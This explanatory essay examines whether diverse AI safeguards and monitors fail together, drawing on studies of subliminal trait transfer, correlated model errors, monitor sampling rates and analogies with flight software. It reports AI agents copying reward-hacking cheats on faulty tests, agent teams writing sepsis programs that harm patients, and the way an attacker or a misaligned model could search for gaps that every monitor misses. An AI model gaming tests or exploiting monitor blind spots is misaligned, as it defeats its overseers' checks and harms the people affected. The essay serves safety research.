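Safeguards can share serving code, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect how well a classifier judges text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026 in which the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. A second classifier with a completely different lineage would not have helped if it had depended on the same serving code. Safety training is harder to skip this way because it is built into the model's weights.

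### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The models' training data included synthetic data, which usually means text written by other models.

When it announced the models, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. It expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is sound, but sharing a model also means sharing its faults. If the assessment missed a fault in the weights of Mythos 5, Fable 5 has it too, and only Fable 5's extra safeguards could catch the effects.

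The monitors are also Claude models. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 check the company's internal traffic offline. Opus 4.6 reads everything models write when they reason at length inside common agent software. Opus 4.8 also reads the prompts, but it checks only 25 per cent of high-impact actions by common coding agents and 0.2 per cent of most other traffic involving tools.

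A monitor that reads only a sample of exchanges can miss misbehaviour, whether or not it is related to the model it monitors. At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, Opus 4.8 has a 1 in 500 chance of reading any particular exchange. If a model misbehaved in 500 exchanges, Opus 4.8 would have about a 63 per cent chance of reading at least one of them, and it would still have to recognise the problem.

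Testing the layers separately cannot show how often they fail together. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that its red team, people who deliberately try to defeat a safeguard, had attacked one key component of the monitoring system and not the whole system.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

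A shared teacher can affect a model in ways that nobody would notice by reading the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment, which works like this:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls.
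2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers train a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a control student, which learned from the numbers of a teacher with no special instruction.

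The first student names the owl more often, although it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. The teacher could also pass on misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour.

Their explanation depends on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. A change that makes the teacher prefer owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces. When an identical model is trained to imitate those numbers, its weights tend to move in the same direction as the teacher's, so it picks up the preference too. Training a model with different starting weights on the same numbers need not have this effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original results, the trait passed only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely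 matched behaviour.

### What later experiments found

van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B. (Developers publish the weights of such models, so anyone can train them further.) In the most striking case, a control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06 per cent of answers. A student that learned from the numbers of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78 per cent. The numbers looked almost normal. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate a teacher's lists from control lists, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

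The effect was uneven. For some animals it was reversed, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost none. Van der Weijden and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may be able to avoid the effect. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) changed how they trained the student and produced the effect in models that had seemed immune, so Ministral's resistance may depend on the training method.

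Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect occurs beyond one training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found the same contrast with 25,800 lists of numbers. A student with the smallest add-on named the cat in 87 per cent of answers, and a fully trained one in 3 per cent. With much more data, though, full training passed on the preference too. The effect is therefore not an artefact of LoRA, although LoRA makes it much stronger.

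*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a direct test of whether the two models need a common base, using the unrelated models OLMo and Qwen and three animals. There was no sign of transfer in either direction. For example, Qwen named the cat in 2.0 per cent of answers before training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, and in 1.2 per cent afterwards.

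*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison. The researchers used variants of small models from the Pythia family. Some variants started from the same random weights but were trained on the data in a different order, and others started from different weights. For each pairing of variants, the researchers counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

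| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Model size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was weak but well above chance, so a common starting point is not necessary, though it makes a large difference. The typical gain fell from 35 percentage points to less than 1 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, although one such pair gained 61. These models are tiny by current standards, and the percentages depend partly on the training settings that Tang and colleagues tried.

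Ordinary text can carry a preference from one model family to another more easily than numbers can. In experiments that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model answered everyday requests, and a filter removed every visible reference to its preference. Student models from other families, trained on the filtered answers, still acquired the preference. Later investigators found that the text had kept subtle traces of it, which people and AI judges could often identify, so the students may have learned from those traces in the ordinary way.

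A trait can also survive a long chain of models. Vo and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the owl-preferring model generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, the second in 55.6 per cent and the last in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The rates are not typical, because the researchers chose two of their three chains for the unusually high number of the first model's answers that passed the filter.

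When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standing instruction, the tenth-generation model stopped mentioning owls, but its measured internal activity still pointed towards the owl preference on every prompt. A developer who tested only what the model wrote, and only without that instruction, would have concluded that the preference was gone.

Judges can also pass on traits to the models they score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model acquired a judge's trait even though it received only the judge's scores and none of its writing. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and another's. A developer who uses one model both to train an assistant and to monitor it may therefore be making the two more alike.

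These experiments show that a model can inherit a hidden trait from a related model, but not that a monitor will overlook whatever related models do. A monitor that has inherited a preference for owls can still recognise a request for a weapon. An inherited trait becomes dangerous if it affects the monitor's judgement, for example by making the monitor lenient towards deception. Measuring how often related models misjudge the same case requires counting their errors.

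Hu and colleagues offer developers a way to check training data for such traits by searching for the instruction that best explains a set of training examples. In tests on number lists from Qwen teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, 18 of the 20 instructions the method recovered named the right animal.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

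| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The chance baselines depend on the number of answer options. A Helm question has four, so two models that pick at random among the three wrong answers will agree a third of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have ten options, so chance agreement is less likely.

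Random guessing is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that, on a four-option question, 70 per cent of wrong answers go to one option, 20 per cent to another and 10 per cent to the last. When two unrelated models both erred, they would then choose the same wrong answer with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, compared with one third if they guessed at random. Some of the measured agreement must therefore come from the questions, and choosing models of different lineage would not remove it.

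Models with a shared lineage still agreed more often. On the HuggingFace data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. On Helm, being from the same company added only about 2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

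Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong. A monitor usually accepts or rejects an action, and two monitors that wrongly accept the same action have failed together, whatever their reasons. Kim and colleagues came closer to this situation when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself. The overstatement was largest for models from its own company or family.

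### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

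similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The metric, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

For example, suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions and always answer with certainty. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and make the same mistake on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.013, so chance agreement is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

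Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The measure assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so it has the same weakness as Kim and colleagues' baseline. But similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones, so difficulty alone is less likely to explain the trend.

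Both groups found that better models make more similar errors, even when different companies built them. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not hold for every task. When Nogueira and colleagues compared AI-written programs, the stronger models had more distinctive failures.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether AI judges are more likely to accept answers from models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B got 51 per cent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 per cent.

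The pattern held for all nine judges. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models resembled the judges more and also deserved higher scores. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

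### Why forecasting errors look more alike than they are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

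The figure is not comparable with the others because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two models that forecast the same event have the same outcome subtracted from their forecasts, and this alone makes their errors correlated.

Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events they forecast. Each says "about 50 per cent" every time, with small independent random variations, and half the events happen. Both errors are close to −0.5 when an event happens and close to +0.5 when it does not. If the random variations have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between the errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96, even though the forecasters share no bias or false belief.

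A fairer test would look separately at the events that happened and those that did not, so that the outcome was the same within each group. In Spiro's data, all three models on average overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

### From a correlation to a joint miss rate

For safeguards, the useful quantity is how often two monitors miss the same harmful case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that gives it from each monitor's miss rate, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their misses:

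P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent monitors, and the second is the excess caused by correlation. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of cases and the correlation is 0.25, then

P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0325, or 3.25 per cent.

Two independent monitors would together miss 1 per cent of cases, and two identical ones would miss 10 per cent. The second monitor is still worth having because it cuts misses by about two thirds, but anyone who assumed independence would have expected a cut of nine tenths.

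The same correlation does more damage to the prediction when the monitors are better:

| Correlation | Joint misses if each monitor misses 10% | Joint misses if each monitor misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.25, assuming independence understates how often monitors miss together by a factor of about 3 for the weaker monitors and about 26 for the better ones. When misses are rare, the correlation has almost the same effect as beta, the share of failures with a common cause.

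The formula covers only two monitors. If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of cases and every pair misses 3.25 per cent together, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 3.25 per cent. A developer would have to measure how often all three fail on the same case.

### Text judgements, internal readings and model families

Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging in size from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They gave pairs of models the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one, which they call false agreement. The claims came from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews.

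The researchers obtained each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A model may contain information that does not appear in its answer, so probes might catch errors that two models' written answers share.

The written answers leaned towards "yes", so the researchers adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did. Both models' answers then accepted 13.3 per cent of false claims, against 9.1 per cent for one type of probe. The formula shows where the improvement came from:

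| Source of the joint errors | Written answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but their errors were no less correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the answers). The probes may have been more accurate partly because the researchers had trained them on labelled examples but used the models' answers as they were.

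Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26. It hardly changed false agreement, which was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9 per cent) than within them (8.4 per cent). Two families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues excluded these two models, the correlation was still lower across families, but false agreement was at most about one percentage point lower.

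The formula shows why such a gain is easy to lose. Suppose a developer has a monitor that misses 10 per cent of cases and wants to add a second. A monitor from the same family that also misses 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.36, would bring joint misses down to 4.2 per cent. A monitor from another family with the same miss rate but a correlation of 0.26 would bring them down to 3.3 per cent. But if the monitor from the other family missed 15 per cent by itself, joint misses would be 4.3 per cent, and the one from the same family would be slightly better.

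Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some joint errors without knowing the right answers. They showed the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. For the adjusted written answers, this test exposed 30 to 78 per cent of false agreements, depending on the dataset. The test cannot expose a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

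The study's main limit is that the models judged fixed statements, whereas a monitor reads what another model has written or done. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more in that setting. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offered it. Even in this simple task, false agreement between pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, a far wider spread than the difference between related and unrelated models. Testing two monitors together is therefore a better way to judge how often they share errors than checking whether they come from the same model family.

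## Whether the two flight cases carry over to AI safeguards

The argument from flight software to dissimilar AI safeguards has four premises:

1. Copies of one design give no protection against its design faults.
2. The AI safeguard failures that matter come from design faults.
3. A safeguard of a different lineage fails on sufficiently different inputs.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

Flight 501 is direct evidence only for the premise about copies. The Shuttle bears on the other premises, but its fixed programs had to handle physical conditions, whereas AI models give varying answers and sometimes have to handle people who are trying to defeat them.

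### Copies of one model

A developer who runs the same monitor on two servers can survive the loss of one, but any flaw in the monitor's weights will be on both. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) argues that hardware redundancy is less applicable to the most advanced AI systems because they are software. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, name a lack of diversity as a key factor in the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

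The premise holds only if the copies receive the same inputs. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small models approve or refuse payments that an AI agent proposed. The models came from four families, and each family had one model checking payments against each of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. When false evidence in one source reliably led models to approve a fraudulent payment, the models reading that source failed together, whatever their family, and those reading other sources did not. Against false evidence, two copies of one model reading different sources were therefore safer than two unrelated models reading the same source.

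Ariane 5's SRIs had little of this protection, because their separate sensors measured the motion of the same rocket.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a monitor may miss a harmful request on one run and catch it on the next. Such errors behave like random faults, and running several copies of the same monitor can compensate for them.

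Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. Monitor A has a one-in-ten chance of missing any harmful request each time it runs, while Monitor B always misses the same tenth of them. If a developer runs each monitor three times and blocks a request when any run flags it, A's misses fall to 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, while B still misses 1 in 10.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of real models' error is of each kind. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

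error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same between attempts, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. In a test on science questions, averaging several attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging eight attempts left about an eighth of the variance but did not change the bias.

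The random share of the error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and perhaps less so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently. If so, adding copies would help AI safeguards much more than it could have helped Ariane 5.

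But the tasks in this study had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training objectives matched what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers specify an objective badly, consistent error would dominate as models improve. A safeguard with a gap in its written policy would have this problem. Running copies of a model also doesn't prevent failures unrelated to the model's judgement, such as when Anthropic's classifiers did not run on contractors' chats.

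The premise that the important failures are design faults is therefore only partly true. A monitor can read the same record several times, whereas an agent usually cannot repeat an action it has taken in the world. Developers can use repeated readings to measure how much of a monitor's error is random, and they need a different safeguard only for the errors that remain.

### Which alignment techniques fail in the same conditions

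Dung and Mai asked the same question about the techniques that developers use, or might use, to make a model safe in the first place. They compared seven:

- **Human feedback:** People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** Another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
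- **Debate:** Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** Researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and change it.
- **Scientist AI:** Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** A person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and the combined result trains a stronger system.

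They then judged whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. Rearranged by condition, their table looks like this:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Techniques that should hold | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to pay the technique's cost, including lost performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate |
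| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
| Models start to feign good behaviour early in their development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate, Scientist AI, iterated amplification | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Human feedback, representation engineering, iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
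| Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification | |
| Models apply their safety training to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | Scientist AI | |

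Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to current models, but they could all fail under the same five conditions. According to Dung and Mai, they share these conditions because all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of data, and all assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. They conclude that relying on these techniques alone is very risky.

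Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only condition that could make both fail is dangerous generalisation from safety training. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. They also argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in unusual conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They add that developers should proceed more cautiously if the available techniques share most of their failures.

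The table records judgements that Dung and Mai call exploratory. Each entry means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques with the same entry might still fail on different occasions. The table and the text also disagree in places. For example, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure condition for iterated amplification, but according to the text, systems trained this way may be prone to both.

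The paper covers techniques for building safe models but not the classifiers and monitors that check them, although it calls monitoring a promising addition. This limits the comparison with the Shuttle. Human feedback and AI feedback can both shape the same model, but the result is still one set of weights. Using both is more like inspecting PASS twice than like flying PASS with the BFS, because there is no second system to take over if both methods miss a fault.

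### Whether a different lineage is different enough

Measurements of monitors and other models give limited support to the premise that models from different lineages differ enough. Models from different families still share many errors, and more accurate models tend to share more of them. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors from nine lineages and found that mixing lineages did not measurably improve detection, whereas the skill of individual monitors mattered a great deal.

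Monitors that are otherwise unrelated can fail together if they follow the same written policy. Suppose a policy should cover ten kinds of harmful request, all equally common, but omits one. Two monitors that follow it both miss every request of the omitted kind and, independently of each other, 5 per cent of the rest.

- One monitor misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5 per cent of all harmful requests.
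- Both monitors miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 10.2 per cent.

More monitors could never bring this below 10 per cent. Adding the missing item to the policy would help more than adding a second monitor, just as a better specification would have protected both SRIs on Flight 501.

AI safeguards have one advantage over flight software here. A flight program does only what its programmers wrote, but a language model has learned about many dangers that its policy may not mention, so it might flag a dangerous request that the policy's writers forgot to cover. For this to work, the developer would have to let the model go beyond the policy, and it would then probably block more harmless requests too.

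Zanolini's experiment suggests that the choice of model matters more for some errors than for others. Misleading text also led small monitor models from every family to refuse correct payments. Among the larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same error, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored the text and Gemini 4 Argon ignored it in all but one case. Replacing one small model with another from a different family would not have helped, but choosing a model that resists such text would have helped a good deal.

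How different the monitors need to be depends on the target failure rate. With the moderate correlation used earlier, adding a second monitor cuts misses from 10 per cent to 3.25 per cent. That is useful for a company that wants fewer failures, but it is far above the one-in-a-billion failure rates that aircraft designers aim for.

### False alarms, weaker models and complexity

A second AI safeguard is much easier to obtain than a second flight program. NASA had to pay a separate team for years, whereas an AI developer can often use an existing model. Most of the burden comes later, when both safeguards are running, and false alarms may be the largest part of it.

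Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Each of two monitors misses 10 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The correlation between the two monitors' errors is 0.25 for both kinds of error.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Two monitors, block if either objects | about 97 | about 17,400 |
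| Two monitors, block only if both object | about 83 | about 2,600 |

If either monitor can block a request, the second one stops seven more harmful requests and about 7,400 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons but not for requests about rude language. Blocking only the requests that both monitors flag reduces false alarms but lets through more harmful requests than a single monitor would. The Shuttle's engineers had a similar problem when the BFS delayed the first launch over a timing error that later analysis found to be harmless.

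Zanolini found that combining the monitors' verdicts differently can reduce the number of correct payments blocked. One rule approved a payment if the monitors in favour had read at least two different sources between them. It blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 per cent, and both stopped fraud equally well.

Using a weaker second model as a monitor saves money, but a small monitor usually has the same job as a large one and does it less well. The BFS and Orion's backup are also simpler than the programs they back up, but they have the easier job of getting the crew home. In the comparison of AI-written programs by Nogueira and colleagues, no mixture of models did better than the best single model.

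Every extra safeguard also adds connections that can fail. On the Shuttle, the connection between PASS and the BFS contained four errors of the highest severity. *Towards Identifying and Closing Gaps in Assurance of Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2020) supports diversity, particularly in safety mechanisms, but advises developers to weigh its benefits against greater complexity and more openings for attack. Whether an extra safeguard is worth adding depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many harmless requests the safeguard would block.

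### Opponents that search for a gap

No one searches for a trajectory that will defeat both of a rocket's computers. A person trying to misuse an AI system may search for a request that every safeguard misses, and a misaligned model might do the same. The probability that all the safeguards fail therefore depends partly on how effective that search is, not only on how often such requests arise in ordinary use.

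In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, two versions failed together on 1 input in 10,000 because hard inputs were rare. If an attacker sends only hard inputs, the same versions fail together on 1 in 100 of them.

Each finished version either handles a particular input correctly or does not, so an attacker who finds an input that defeats both can reuse it until the developer notices. The average failure rate over all inputs then no longer describes the risk. A second safeguard still helps if it makes such inputs rarer and harder to find. But developers cannot estimate its value from ordinary traffic alone, and tests with deliberate attacks cover only the attacks that the testers try.

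*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post, accepts that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might break every safeguard at once, but argues that in practice the AI would not know exactly which defences its developers had in place. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details secret, but it weakens as developers publish them. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed which models monitor its internal traffic. Secrecy also suggests a reason, absent in flight, to use a monitor from a different lineage. A model could presumably predict the behaviour of a copy of itself better than that of a monitor built elsewhere.

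### Agents that copy a cheat

AI agents that read each other's work can persuade each other to behave differently, so their failures may become correlated while they are running. PASS could send bad data to the BFS, but it could not influence the BFS in this way.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty.

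Agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of each member's code, with code marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Seeing an accepted cheat makes joint failures much more likely. With GPT-4.1, 9 per cent of agents cheated when the record showed no cheats, and 86 per cent when it showed one accepted cheat. If two such agents acted independently, both would cheat in about 0.8 per cent of cases (0.09 × 0.09). If the second always saw the first one's accepted work, both would cheat in about 7.7 per cent (0.09 × 0.86). The weights are the same in both calculations, so testing each agent alone would not reveal the difference.

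Cheating spread between agents even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label may act as permission, and that a teammate's code shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code cannot. The result supports the second explanation, because almost all of the cheats these agents saw had been rejected.

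Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat and 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12 per cent. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is the study's best evidence for mixing lineages, because an agent that does not copy could warn the others. A warning would help more if it came before the system accepted the cheat. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents that had been warned, 20 per cent copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted.

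The result for Claude may not hold for other models or tasks. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. About 80 per cent of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most experiments began with a planted cheat. The agents were doing work rather than checking it, so the study shows how failures can spread but does not measure how often monitors would copy each other.

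### Agents that leave the checking to others

Adding agents can weaken safety even when none of them cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The agents in each team used the same Claude model and shared one workspace.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points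 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for two other models.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a developer could not have predicted how a team would behave from the model's general ability or its results on another task.

The researchers had another Claude model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the harm when they did discover it. On average across the models, teams scored 24 points below single agents on the sepsis task, but only 4 points below after the researchers allowed for those three behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The evidence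 was weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the whole system's safety requirements, and one agent became responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program.

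Garman had a similar worry about the Shuttle's human teams because he thought the backup had taken pressure off PASS's developers. If a company adds a second monitor, the people or agents responsible for the first could also check less carefully. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams that mixed models, so their study cannot show whether mixing models from different lineages would reduce the problem.

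Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly concludes from three real incidents that the safe behaviour of individual agents often does not carry over to the group.

### Barriers like those between PASS and the BFS

PASS accepted no software-generated data from the BFS, and the BFS checked the little data it took from PASS. The agents in the two studies had no comparable barriers. Vaid's agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it, and Srinivasan and colleagues' agents worked on the same files.

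Agents that build one product together need to share some of their work, while monitors need to share less. A monitor must read what an agent did, but it can give its verdict without seeing other monitors' verdicts first, and other agents do not need to see the cheats it rejects. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also stop them from spreading, but nobody has tested this.

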